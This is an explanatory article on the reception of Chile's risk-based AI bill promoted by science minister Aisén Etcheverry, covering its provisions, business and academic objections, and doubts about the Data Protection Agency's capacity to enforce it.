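# Reception and Criticism of the Chilean AI Bill Championed by Aisén Etcheverry

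## What the bill proposed and how Etcheverry defended it

Chile's artificial intelligence bill would regulate AI according to how much harm each use could do. President Gabriel Boric's government sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on 7 May 2024 (file number Boletín 16.821-19). The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Science Ministry) had drafted it, taking its risk levels from the European Union's AI Act of the same year. Business groups and several legal scholars objected to the European model, and other critics doubted that the bill would protect people or that Chile could enforce it. In December 2026 the bill was still before the Senate, and a new government had just proposed to replace its text, as Olmos and Rivera reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (2026).

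Aisén Etcheverry, the bill's main advocate, was science minister from 10 March 2023 until her resignation took effect on 23 July 2025, according to the decree in Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2025). She left for a strategic planning post in the presidency, and the former university rector Aldo Valle took over the ministry, as CNN Chile noted on its page *Aisén Etcheverry*.

### How a bill moves through the Chilean Congress

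A Chilean bill has to pass both chambers in the same wording. In the first chamber, a specialised committee votes "in general", on whether to legislate at all, and then "in particular", article by article. The Finance Committee also examines any article that costs public money. The full chamber then votes in general. If members have proposed amendments, the bill returns to the specialised committee for a second round before the full chamber votes on the details. At that point members can ask for separate votes on single provisions, and any provision that loses is removed from the text sent to the other chamber.

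The second chamber repeats these steps. If it changes the text, the first chamber votes on the changes, and a mixed committee of both chambers tries to settle any remaining disagreements. The government can propose amendments during this process. The most drastic kind is a replacement amendment (*indicación sustitutiva*), which replaces the bill's text but keeps its place in the process.

In April 2023, before the government introduced its bill, deputies had filed a motion to regulate AI, robotics and related technologies (Boletín 15.869-19). In *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, its handover report to the next government, the Science Ministry (MinCiencia) wrote that the motion focused heavily on definitions and prohibitions and offered few incentives. The government nevertheless decided to merge the two proposals so that they would not compete, and the Chamber's committee on science and the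 future used the government's text as the base.

### Who and what the bill covered

That text, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024), consists of a message from the president followed by 31 permanent articles and four transitional ones. The bill takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

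Under Article 2, the bill applied to providers, meaning any person, company or state body that develops an AI system and puts it on the Chilean market, whether or not they charge for it. It also applied to deployers in Chile (those who use a system other than privately) and to importers, distributors and authorised representatives based there. Providers and deployers abroad were covered whenever someone used their system's output in Chile. If a Santiago recruiting firm bought candidate rankings from a foreign company, for example, the law would have applied to that company. Without this clause, the law would have missed many systems, since more than 90 per cent of advanced AI models come from the United States, China and Europe, according to OECD figures that MinCiencia cites.

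The bill allowed three exemptions. The Defence Ministry could exempt national defence systems, which it would list in a classified resolution. Research and testing before a system reached the market were exempt as long as they respected fundamental rights, but tests in real conditions were not. Free and open-source components were exempt unless a provider sold them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system.

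### The four levels of risk

Article 5 sorted uses of AI into four levels. The bill had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so the same model could fall under light duties in a chatbot and heavy ones in a hiring tool.

The examples below come from the ministry's May 2024 announcement, which Radio Nuevo Mundo published as *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024). The bill set fines in UTM, Chile's inflation-adjusted monthly tax unit. The conversions use rates of 72,802 pesos to the UTM and 1,027.82 pesos to the dollar, which the newspaper Diario Financiero displayed with the article by Olmos and Rivera in December 2026.

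| Level | Example | Consequence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Sexual deepfakes that exploit the vulnerability of children | Ban | 20,000 UTM (1.46 billion pesos, US$1.4 million) |
| High risk | Software that filters job applications and rates candidates | Permission, with extra duties | 10,000 UTM (728 million pesos, US$708,000) |
| Limited risk | A public service's chatbot that answers queries in its field | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (364 million pesos, US$354,000) |
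| No evident risk | Film or song recommendations | No specific duties | None |

Only the bans were spelled out in the bill itself. Article 6 prohibited seven kinds of system:

- systems that use imperceptible techniques to lead people into acts that damage their health;
- systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities to change their behaviour harmfully, a category that also took in systems harmful to sexual integrity;
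- biometric categorisation from sensitive personal data, where it leads to harmful or discriminatory treatment;
- general social scoring with the same effect;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live face recognition on street cameras;
- face databases built by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or closed-circuit television;
- systems that infer emotions at work, in schools, in criminal justice or at borders.

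The ban on real-time identification had a wide exception. Police and prosecutors could use the technology to prevent, investigate and punish crimes, and to protect against threats to public security.

The bill classed a system as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. Under article 8, its operators had to assess risks continuously throughout its life and govern the data used to train it. They had to write clear technical documentation and build in logs of security events. People had to be able to understand reasonably well how the system worked, and technically trained staff had to be able to supervise it. The system also needed adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Many of these duties came with qualifiers such as "adequate" or "as far as technically possible", and a later regulation was to set their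 minimum content. An operator whose system fell short had to switch it off, withdraw it or recall it immediately.

### The list, and classification without a certificate

In practice, a list that did not yet exist would determine which products were high-risk. A new Technical Advisory Council on AI would propose the list and revise it at least every two years, and the Science Ministry would issue it as a regulation within twelve months of the law's publication. The science minister or a delegate would chair the council. Eight of its other fifteen members would represent ministries and public agencies. The minister would choose the remaining seven: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. None of them would be paid.

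Companies would use the list to classify their own systems and then follow the rules for each system's level. Etcheverry explained in the Radio Nuevo Mundo text that the government had decided not to require certification or analysis of technologies before they entered the market. The bill's articles do not provide for a licence or for approval before sale.

The bill therefore relied on control after the fact. Article 24 attached fines to only three things: using a banned system, breaching article 8, and failing to disclose that a limited-risk system is a machine. Wrong classification was not an offence in itself, but a company that treated a high-risk hiring tool as harmless would have risked a fine for neglecting its article 8 duties if the authority found out. The eight general principles in article 4, including non-discrimination and environmental wellbeing, bound every operator but carried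 no fine of their own.

### Penalties, appeals and damages

The authority was the Data Protection Agency, which Congress had not yet created when it received the bill. The government chose the Agency, reasoning that every AI system runs on data. The Agency could open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand information from any operator and summon witnesses. The operator had fifteen working days to answer the charges, and the whole procedure could last no more than six months. In setting a fine, the Agency had to weigh how long the breach had lasted, how many people it had affected, the company's size and sales, and what the company had done to limit the damage.

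A company that thought the decision unlawful had fifteen days to challenge it in the Court of Appeals where the company was domiciled. That court could suspend the decision if it threatened irreparable harm, and could uphold, change or annul the penalty. Its ruling could be appealed to the Supreme Court. Congress asked the Supreme Court for its opinion on this appeal process, and the judges replied in June 2024 with the Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024). They found the process broadly in line with the model they recommend for disputes with public authorities, but asked Congress to specify what kind of appeal they would hear.

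Anyone harmed by an AI system could separately sue the operator for compensation and for an end to the harmful conduct, under a fast-track civil procedure. The president's message describes this as liability for fault, so a victim could not win by proving damage alone.

### Sandboxes, small firms and copyright

The bill included two sets of measures meant to keep its rules from stifling new companies. One allowed any state body to open a regulatory sandbox in its own field, where a company could test a system under supervision for a limited time before launch. The company and the authority would agree on a plan. As long as the company kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, it would pay no administrative fines, though it would remain liable for harm to third parties. The authority could stop the test if the company failed to reduce a significant risk.

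Small firms would get priority access to existing sandboxes, subject to the available budget, along with training programmes. The ministry could also set lighter standards for them under article 8. The bill did not give them a seat on the advisory council, but the government would ask an existing consultative council of small businesses for its opinions.

Article 31 would have added a text and data mining exception to copyright law. It would have let anyone copy lawfully published works for statistical analysis by computer without asking or paying the owner, unless the analysis was a disguised way of exploiting the works. The government presented the exception as a modernisation suited to training AI systems.

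### Etcheverry's case for the bill

A month after she became minister, with ChatGPT in the news, Etcheverry called back the experts who had advised the ministry on its 2021 AI policy and told them that "fear is addressed with knowledge", Mediabanco reported. When she defended the bill a year later, she began by arguing that rules should be proportionate. In the Radio Nuevo Mundo text, she said that an algorithm designed to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music, and that the law should not treat them alike. Her example conveys the idea well, but the bill's articles drew a less clear line. They banned hidden manipulation only where it led to harm to health, not all influence on emotions, and an advertising system that plays on people's moods could have been placed at any of several risk levels.

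Etcheverry made the case for the bill in a talk at ICARE, a Chilean business association. Her slides, ICARE's *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), are dated 31 May 2024. Before discussing the bill, they list AI systems the Chilean state already uses: one that manages hospital waiting lists, one that raises risk alerts for victims of domestic violence, and one that detects criminal networks. They also rank Chile first in that year's Latin American AI index and cite an average return of 2.8 dollars for each dollar invested in AI. On this view, AI was already in use in Chile, and the useful question was which rules would let the market keep growing. However, the figures do not measure how a law would affect investment.

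The government answered that point mainly by appealing to legal certainty. In the message from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, Boric's government argued that those who design and sell AI need to know what the law requires of them, and that the law should set broad, simple standards and leave details to regulation so that it could keep up with the technology. MinCiencia later argued more sharply that without clear rules, companies face legal, reputational and operational risks that deter serious investors. Leaving the high-risk list to a regulation made the law easier to update, but a company reading the bill in May 2024 could not be sure which duties it would have.

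The next argument was that protection helps AI to spread by building trust. People have reason to avoid AI if they fear it will discriminate against them or cannot tell whether they are talking to a machine. The Santiago Chamber of Commerce's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a set of slides on the bill posted in June 2025, lists "innovation with trust" among the reasons for regulating now. The argument is plausible, and it explains why a ministry whose job is to promote technology took on the task of restricting it. But the ministry offered no evidence of how much such a law would increase adoption.

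Etcheverry also argued that the bill would fit well with the countries with which Chile trades technology, because the drafters had drawn on European rules and on principles agreed at UNESCO and the OECD. Her last ICARE slide lists "regulatory interoperability" first among the challenges and also includes "international influence". When she launched the updated national AI policy the same month, she said that this time, unlike in earlier technological waves, "Chile decides to be a protagonist" (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta*, 2024). The worry behind this, spelled out in the CCS slides, is that Latin America will depend on platforms and rules that others define.

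The ministry did seek that role. In November 2024 it organised a meeting of parliamentarians on AI in Santiago with the Chamber of Deputies and the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. The Forum's *Encuentro Parlamentario* (2024) lists Etcheverry as scheduled to give a welcome address. However, adopting a classification that Europe had already settled served compatibility more directly than influence.

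### Who supported the bill

The clearest political support came from the committee on science and the future, which unanimously approved the bill in general after 41 public hearings, 24 on the deputies' motion and 17 on the government's text. According to MinCiencia, other ministries also backed the proposal, and several political sectors were concerned about unregulated AI. A unanimous vote in general means only that every committee member wanted a law on the subject, and the agreement did not last once the full Chamber voted.

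Some lawyers also welcomed the text. In a summary for clients, Silva Ordóñez, an associate attorney, called it a significant step forward because it followed international standards and protected fundamental rights through well-defined risk levels. In the Universidad de Chile essay *Proyecto de ley que regula la inteligencia artificial en Chile*, Magliona Markovicth (2024) described it as a pioneering effort to balance innovation with rights, though the essay is subtitled as a critical analysis. Businesses most heavily criticised the bill's alignment with the EU AI Act, which Silva Ordóñez had counted in its favour.

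## Too European and too costly: the objections of business and legal scholars

Critics objected that the bill's definitions covered too much, that its European model did not suit Chile, and that its duties would slow innovation. They often treated these as a single objection, but each needs different evidence.

Many of the critics had a stake in the outcome. Amazon, which gave its views to the Chamber of Deputies' committee on science and the future in 2024, sells AI services that the bill would have covered. The Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), which commented the same year, represents internet companies. The Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS) represents more than 2,500 businesses, according to The Sociable's *Balancing innovation and ethics*.

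The most detailed criticism came from the Universidad Católica (UC), whose public policy centre asked two legal scholars and a member of the mathematics faculty to contribute to the debate in Congress. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) examined the text after the deputies had cut it to 18 permanent articles and sent it to the Senate. As academics, they would not have borne the costs of compliance, but the circle of academic critics was small. Sebastián Dueñas, another prominent critic, is a researcher in the UC law, science and technology programme, where Aránguiz is deputy director.

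### Definitions that cover too much

Amunátegui and colleagues report that Amazon told the committee the bill defined unacceptable and high risk too broadly and might contradict or duplicate existing law. CENIA, the national AI research centre, also found the two categories too broad, and the Transparency Council, a public body, also worried about duplication. Amunátegui had said in 2024 that some definitions served no purpose. The bill had four separate entries on biometrics that could have been merged, and it defined an "emotion recognition system" without using the term again.

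Libertad y Desarrollo (LyD), a free-market think tank, tried to show the practical effects of such breadth in *Una regulación que no impida el desarrollo de la inteligencia artificial* (2025). It imagined a system that detects people in underground stations who may be about to take their own lives and alerts the guards. LyD wrote that the bill would ban this as emotion recognition. The bill probably would not have done so, because its ban on inferring emotions covered only workplaces, schools, criminal justice and borders. LyD had relied on the broad definition that no other article used, which lends some support to Amunátegui's complaint about stray definitions.

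LyD's example about credit is stronger. A bank can use AI to notice that a customer is withdrawing cash more often or has stopped paying a phone bill, and offer help before the customer defaults. The same data might show that women repay more reliably than men, or older people more reliably than younger ones. The bill banned general social scoring if it led to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment, and a higher interest rate harms the person who pays it. The European ban is narrower because it covers harmful treatment only where it is disproportionate or unjustified, or occurs in a setting unrelated to the original data. The EU AI Act lists credit scoring separately as a high-risk use. On this point, copying Europe more closely would have made the Chilean text clearer.

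Companies raised similar fears with the ministry directly. On 26 June 2025, Camila Aguayo, an adviser to Etcheverry, presented the bill at an online CCS meeting. Attendees included representatives of the retailers Cencosud and Sodimac, the pharmacy chain Farmacias Ahumada and the mining company SQM. According to CCS's *Minuta de reunión* (2025), participants worried that readers could take the wording as a ban on AI itself. Aguayo replied that the bill was inspired by the European model but adapted it to Chile, and that the ministry was open to comments. On 2 July, the press release *Tech and business sector concerns over Chile's Artificial Intelligence bill* (2025), carried by BNamericas, made the sector's objections public.

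The bill never contained a general ban, but using one of the prohibited systems carried its highest fine. Companies therefore had good reason to want a clearer definition of what was prohibited, which Aguayo's offer to keep talking did not provide.

### Can a law sort general-purpose models?

Amunátegui and colleagues make an objection that better drafting would not remove. The first draft of the European law, from 2021, predates the widespread use of generative AI. It sorted systems by function, which works for software that does one job. A general-purpose model can write advertisements, summarise medical records and rank job applicants, so its function does not determine its risk. The EU later added a chapter on these models that relies partly on computing power, presuming a systemic risk when training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. The UC scholars regard this as one framework applied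 to very different technologies, too weak for some and too strict for others.

They give the example of a chatbot, whose main legal risk concerns consumer rights if it answers customers' questions but medical liability if it assists in surgery. They conclude that a framework law for AI makes no more sense than a "framework law of electricity" or of mathematics.

The example supports the bill as much as it undermines it. Etcheverry also held that risk depends on use, and the bill would have put the two chatbots at different risk levels. In its June 2025 slides for CCS, the ministry explained that the classification assigns duties to each operator according to its involvement in the system and control over it. A hospital that turned a general model into a surgical tool would therefore be responsible for that choice.

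The objection is stronger for the company that builds the model, because it cannot know what every customer will do with it. The text that reached the Senate made this harder by classifying "uses" rather than systems, while defining "use" to include developing, testing and distributing a system. A developer could therefore be "using" a model before anyone had given it a task, and the risk level of that use would be hard to determine. Europe's separate chapter deals with this problem, however clumsily, and the original Chilean bill had no equivalent.

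### A European model in a smaller country

The charge of copying has a factual basis. The deputies openly based their 2023 motion, which Diario Constitucional (2024) published, on the European regulation. They wrote that the EU had adopted the regulation in 2021, when it was still a draft. The government sent its own bill to Congress about a month before the EU signed its law, too early for the drafters to learn from how the European rules worked in practice. Ximena Lincolao, science minister in the next government, later called the bill "incongruous" and too close to European law, as T13 reported in *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026).

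The ministry replied that Europe was one source among several. Besides the international principles that Etcheverry had invoked, the ministry's slides for CCS list the work of committees in both chambers and round tables with parliamentary advisers, experts and industry. In her slides for ICARE, Etcheverry noted that deputies had heard from about 100 experts on the earlier motion over eight months, and that more than 100 specialists had taken part in a Senate working group. The bill's provisions are a better guide than the breadth of consultation to how far the drafters departed from the European text.

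| Subject | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Chilean bill of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four | Four |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Nearly the same list |
| List of high-risk uses | In annexes to the law | In a later ministry regulation |
| Before a high-risk system goes on sale | The provider must assess and declare that it conforms | No certificate or prior assessment |
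| General-purpose models | Separate chapter | No separate rules |
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned there, in criminal justice and at borders |
| Highest fine for a large company | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 20,000 UTM (US$1.4 million) |

The bill copied the European law's structure and most of its duties, but left out much of the procedure and set far lower fines. It was therefore a copy, but a lighter one than the phrase "a heavy copy" suggests. Whether even this lighter version suited Chile depends on how the country differs from Europe.

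Amunátegui and colleagues first argue that Chile's small AI industry has fewer resources for adapting to new rules. In *Caracterización sector IA chileno* (2025), CCS counted about 400 AI companies with an average of 25 workers. The United States has 17,500 companies, but Chile has 20 per million inhabitants, more than twice the world average of nine. Chile's AI industry is small mainly because the country is small, but its companies would still have few staff to handle demanding rules.

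The UC scholars also argue that the EU built its AI law on established data protection and cybersecurity rules and a population with more digital skills. They cite Centro de Innovación UC's *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024), which argues that Chile needed a simpler law and should first put its data protection and cybersecurity rules into practice. By late 2025 Chile had narrowed the legal gap by passing laws on cybercrime in 2022, financial technology in 2023, and cybersecurity and personal data in 2024. It still had little experience applying the last two, so the objection is more about timing than about the European model.

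LyD objected that the bill assumed AI would be developed in Chile, when the country mostly uses products made abroad, and asked whether treaties would work better than national laws. The bill did cover foreign providers, so this point matters more for buyers. Shops, pharmacies and banks that bought foreign software would have had their own duties as deployers, which helps explain why so few of the companies at the CCS meeting were AI developers.

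Several Latin American governments have nevertheless chosen similar rules. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Deslandes reports that Peru already classifies AI by risk and that Brazil has similar draft legislation. This supports Etcheverry's argument about compatibility, since companies that sell across the region would face familiar risk categories. Andrea Saffie, a partner at a Santiago law firm, told Deslandes that the region still lacks the EU's common legal baseline. Data, consumer and competition rules differ between countries, so using the same risk categories would not by itself create a single market.

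Europe also began to reconsider its own law while Chile was debating the bill. Dueñas told The Sociable that copying the EU's rigidity just as Europeans were trying to soften their framework "would only add friction to Chilean development". In November 2025 the European Commission formally proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The next month, Amunátegui and colleagues treated the talk of extensions as evidence of weaknesses in the law's design. A delay shows that companies and authorities were not ready, but it does not establish that the duties were wrong. Nobody could have measured how the duties affected innovation, because they had not yet taken effect. The safer course for Chile was to wait for the final European timetable before setting its own.

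### What the duties would cost

In *La carrera por regular la inteligencia artificial*, Natalia González (2025), of the Universidad del Desarrollo's research centre Faro, argues that regulation could slow innovation because compliance costs work like a tax, taking money that a company could otherwise spend on research. Today's technology giants grew up before anyone regulated their business and can now afford to comply with almost any rules, while new competitors cannot. She also describes a "pacing problem": technology changes faster than legislators can amend a law, and even the regulations that fill in its details come too slowly. This problem applies to the bill's high-risk list, which the ministry would have had to revise only every two years.

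The research she cites finds that regulation has no uniform effect on innovation. Flexible rules with low compliance costs can encourage it, while costly rules with weak incentives tend to discourage it. She rejects laissez-faire and favours regulatory sandboxes, rules with expiry dates, and evaluation before and after a rule takes effect.

In August 2025 CCS warned that a rigid risk framework could harm technological development, investment and competitiveness, The Sociable reported. Dueñas argued that developers would hold back because the bill threatened heavy penalties without clearly defining "high-risk". ALAI predicted an administrative burden for operators and legal uncertainty over risk categories and civil liability. José Fernández, who runs the company Rayen Salud and chairs the association Pro Salud Chile, objected that the bill lacked economic incentives, according to The Standard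 CIO's *Chile avanza hacia la regulación de la IA en salud* (2024). Saffie feared that extensive European-style duties would strain small firms and push innovation into the informal sector.

Amunátegui and colleagues record that the ministry answered the complaint about cost mainly by repeating that the bill required no prior authorisation. In the slides for CCS, it also presented the sandboxes as an advantage for small companies and start-ups.

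Dropping prior approval would have saved companies time, but the contrast with Europe is smaller than it sounds, because the EU also lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess the systems themselves. The ministry's reply also leaves out the continuing work that article 8 required for high-risk systems. Small firms could have asked for lighter standards, but the ministry did not have to offer them, and a sandbox would have helped only where a public body had opened one.

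Neither Amunátegui and colleagues nor LyD estimated compliance costs in Chile, and González complained that legislators generally lack a clear view of such costs. An estimate based on the May 2024 text would have been difficult because the list of high-risk systems did not exist, so nobody could count the companies that would have duties. For an average Chilean AI company with 25 workers, one full-time compliance officer would make up 4 per cent of the staff. A company that sells hiring software might need one, while a company that recommends songs would not. Foreign competitors of the hiring software company would face the same duties for systems used in Chile.

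The claim that the bill would slow innovation is therefore plausible for small makers of high-risk systems but weak for AI in general. Dueñas's argument about uncertainty is better supported, because the missing list would have affected companies' plans even if their costs had turned out to be low.

### The UC alternative: sector rules and civil liability

Amunátegui and colleagues welcome the bill's sandboxes, its aim of attracting technology investment and, despite their criticism of the model, its alignment with international rules. They find it too lenient in one respect, because it did nothing specific about people who tamper with AI training data, which they consider a serious danger.

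They first propose sectoral regulation. Congress would amend existing laws where it found gaps, and specialised regulators would supervise AI within their own fields, starting with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. The consumer agency had already issued guidance on AI, and the financial regulator had consulted on rules for automated investment advice and trading. The scholars point to Singapore, which has no general AI law, and to Japan, whose 2025 law sets principles without risk categories. They also cite China, but its rules for particular uses of AI are binding, so the lack of a framework law does not necessarily mean light regulation.

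They want stricter control of the state's use of AI than the bill offered. A public body would have to register each AI system it uses to allocate benefits or decide on people's rights, and have it audited before spending money on it. People affected would receive understandable reasons for the decision, though not a full account of how the software works.

Second, the scholars propose deleting the risk categories and the offences and fines attached to them. General technical standards would govern how developers build and train models, whatever their later use. These would include duties to inform users, keep systems traceable, and test them in proportion to the harm a developer could foresee. If a company were certified under an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, courts would presume that it had taken due care (a "safe harbour"). Victims would normally have to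 prove fault, but a court could shift the burden of proof to a company that had destroyed technical evidence or failed to keep its system traceable.

This plan would spare companies from guessing their risk level, and courts would judge actual harm instead of predicted harm. But it would also bring back some of the costs that critics disliked, because certification takes money and staff. The small firms least able to afford it would lose the safe harbour's protection. The plan also relies on technical standards, and Universidad de los Andes' *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) lists dependence on unfinished standards among the problems that Chile and Peru share.

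Sector rules would leave gaps until Congress filled them. Hiring software, the government's own example of high risk, is not among the UC scholars' priorities, so rejected applicants would have to rely on general laws against discrimination and misuse of data. Those applicants might never sue because, as the scholars themselves observe, digital harms are often spread thinly over many people, hard to price, and too small for any one victim to take to court. Yet without the bill's fines, deterring such harms would depend heavily on private lawsuits, at least until regulators had written penalties for each sector.

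## Too weak to protect people: doubts about enforcement and rights

Fines deter companies only if an authority can find breaches and act on them. The bill gave that job to the Data Protection Agency, but the experts the government asked to prepare the Agency's launch doubted that it could do even its original work. Critics also questioned how much the bill would protect people even if a strong authority enforced it.

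### Staff, budget and powers

In June 2025 the government set up an advisory commission, the Comisión Asesora Ministerial para la Implementación de la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales, to prepare for the data protection law (Law 21.719). In its *Primer informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (2025), finished six weeks later, the commission called the Agency's planned staff and budget plainly insufficient. It took these figures from the financial report on the data protection law, so they cover the Agency's work on personal data but not the additional work that supervising AI would have required.

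| Body | Staff | Annual budget (billion pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Agency, first year as planned | 19 | 1.72 |
| Data Protection Agency, later years as planned | 30, plus 3 councillors | 1.66 |
| Data Protection Agency, first year as the commission proposed | 50, plus 3 councillors | 4.18 |
| Transparency Council | 138 | 8.59 |
| Consumer agency (SERNAC) | Up to 420 | 18.92 |

The planned budget came to 9 US cents per inhabitant, compared with 45 cents for the Spanish data authority, 48 for the French and US$1.69 for the British. Those countries are richer, but they also spend two to six times as much relative to the size of their economies.

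The commission also found that the Agency, unlike its foreign counterparts, lacked express authority to inspect and audit organisations or to hire someone else to do so. The AI bill gave the Agency wide powers to request records and reports. Records can show how a company trained its hiring software, but finding out whether the software marks women down usually requires testing it. It is unclear whether the power to request reports would have covered such tests.

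Complaints would have taken up much of the staff's time. Chilean authorities must issue a decision in every case brought to them, and the commission feared that an unprepared Agency would break this rule from its first day. Even the commission's larger version of the Agency had only eight people in its inspection unit, who would have had to cover data use by every company and public body in the country as well as AI cases. The highest fine in the AI bill equalled 85 per cent of the Agency's planned first-year budget. A large company facing such a fine could have spent far more on its defence than the Agency could spend on the case.

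Pay was another weakness. The president of the Agency's council would earn 7.1 million pesos a month and the other councillors 6 million, while heads of comparable Chilean regulators earned about 12 million on average. The implementation commission warned that low pay would deter qualified candidates and make it easier for the companies the Agency supervised to influence it.

The Science Ministry chose the Agency for its expertise in data, but that reason does not address the shortage of staff and money. The ministry does not appear to have answered that criticism in public.

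### An agency without a council

The government's May 2024 announcement of the AI bill, carried by Radio Nuevo Mundo, referred to the "future" Agency, which was still not in place two and a half years later.

Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The commission read the law as allowing the three councillors who would run the Agency to be appointed only in the last 60 days before that date. It listed eleven tasks that the Agency had to finish before the law took effect, including guidance on which uses of data need an impact assessment. The commission called the timetable unrealistic and asked for the Agency to open by June 2026.

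The first attempt to appoint a council failed on 20 May 2026, when the Senate rejected the president's three nominees. They did not get the required support of two thirds of all senators, according to *Proposal for board members of the Personal Data Protection Agency is rejected*, an alert from EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society. The AGPD, a professional association of data protection specialists, called on the government and the Senate to solve the problem before December.

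By August the government was considering a one-year delay. Marcelo Drago, the AGPD's president and a former head of the Transparency Council, argued that any delay should last at most six months and be used only to get the Agency running, as reported in Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026). The association's members make their living from data protection, but the commission that advised the government had also wanted the Agency to open early.

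The government then proposed to postpone the law to December 2027 and enlarge the Agency's council from three members to five. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that the government wanted to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the Agency time to issue its rules. At the committee hearing in October, former senator Felipe Harboe suggested applying the law in stages instead and keeping its substantive rules in force.

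The full Senate voted 33 to 6 for a slightly shorter delay, to 15 October 2027. It also gave councillors six-year terms without reappointment (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, 2026). By 17 November Congress had passed the bill with the October date and the five-member council (Zecchetto, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*, 2026). The bill also provides for appointing the councillors early, so that they can settle how the law applies before it takes effect (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). The Agency had still not opened, which 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives as one reason for the delay.

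*Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), a column in the same newspaper, El Mostrador, argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense if the authorities use them to appoint the council, open the Agency and publish its guidance on time. Two more councillors will not by themselves provide inspectors. If Congress had passed the AI bill quickly in its original form, companies would have had duties under it before anyone could fine them. The new government's 2026 plan to leave penalties to other laws would not fully avoid this problem, because the same Agency will handle cases where AI misuses personal data.

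### Overlapping authorities

Amunátegui and colleagues record the Transparency Council's worry about duplication. The council oversees access to public information and had a direct interest in the question. Especially since 2018, it had made the old privacy law work in the public sector, while private companies faced no effective authority.

The new Agency covers both sectors. Under the AI bill, a person who wanted to know how a ministry's algorithm worked could have asked for documents and complained to the Council if the ministry refused. A complaint that the algorithm had treated the same person unfairly would have gone to the Agency. Two authorities can share such work if the law says which one leads, but each can also wait for the other to act. The ministry does not appear to have replied to the Council on this point.

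### Appeals and compensation

Congress asked the Supreme Court only about appeals (article 27), so the court's opinion does not cover whether the Agency could do its job. The court pointed out that Chile already has around 100 procedures for challenging public authorities, each with its own rules, and said it wants a common model.

The bill differed from that model in a few places. It sent every appeal to the court where the appellant lived, while the judges would let appellants choose the court, for example the one where the authority made its decision. The judges also recommended letting appellants correct a defective filing. In their model, the Court of Appeals' ruling would be final except for review on points of law or procedure.

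Article 27 was open to anyone, not only companies, who thought that a decision halting or ending a case was unlawful and had harmed them. A job applicant whose complaint the Agency shelved could apparently have gone to court. This was one of the bill's more useful provisions for people let down by a slow or timid regulator, though they would have needed a lawyer and a decision they could challenge.

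Under Articles 28 and 29, a victim could bring a civil claim for compensation, an end to the harmful conduct, measures to prevent its repetition, and publication of the judgment in a newspaper at the loser's expense. The Supreme Court supported the fast-track procedure but found part of the publication rule unclear. It also understood these claims to depend on the usual conditions for civil liability.

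Those conditions are hard for an individual to meet. A rejected job applicant would first have to discover that software had ranked her. She would then have to show that the operator had been careless and that she was rejected as a result, using records the operator held. The UC scholars' proposal to shift the burden of proof when a company destroys its records would help her prove her case, but not discover that software had ranked her.

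### Duties without fines

Companies would classify their own systems, so they had a reason to choose the lower of two plausible risk levels and avoid the cost of complying with article 8. Smart (2025) writes in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, a paper for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, that the deputies' 2023 motion put significant emphasis on authorisation in advance. The government's bill deliberately left this out, so protection depended on the Agency noticing mistakes after a system was in use.

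The penalties also had gaps. Article 24 set fines for three breaches, but these did not include violations of article 9's duty to act when a high-risk system went wrong, article 10's duty to monitor it after sale, or the bill's provisions on serious incidents. A company that designed its hiring software properly but ignored later evidence of discrimination might have escaped a fine, unless the Agency could treat the failure as a breach of article 8's duty to manage risks continuously. Congress could have closed this gap by adding articles 9 and 10 to the list.

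### Police cameras and other state uses

BNamericas' *Chile submits AI regulation bill to congress* notes that the ban on live biometric identification had an exception for public security. This exempted the users with the strongest reasons to want the technology. Police could have scanned a crowd at a demonstration to prevent crime, although the ban would still have stopped a shopping centre from identifying its visitors by their faces.

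The EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Its ban on live identification applies specifically to police, who may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The Chilean exception covered crime in general, so on this point the bill was much weaker than its model, and the usual complaint that it copied Europe too closely does not apply.

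The bill banned inferring emotions more widely than the European law does, so it was not lenient towards the police in every respect. But it exempted systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime from the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless the public uses those systems to report crimes. The European law has the same exemption.

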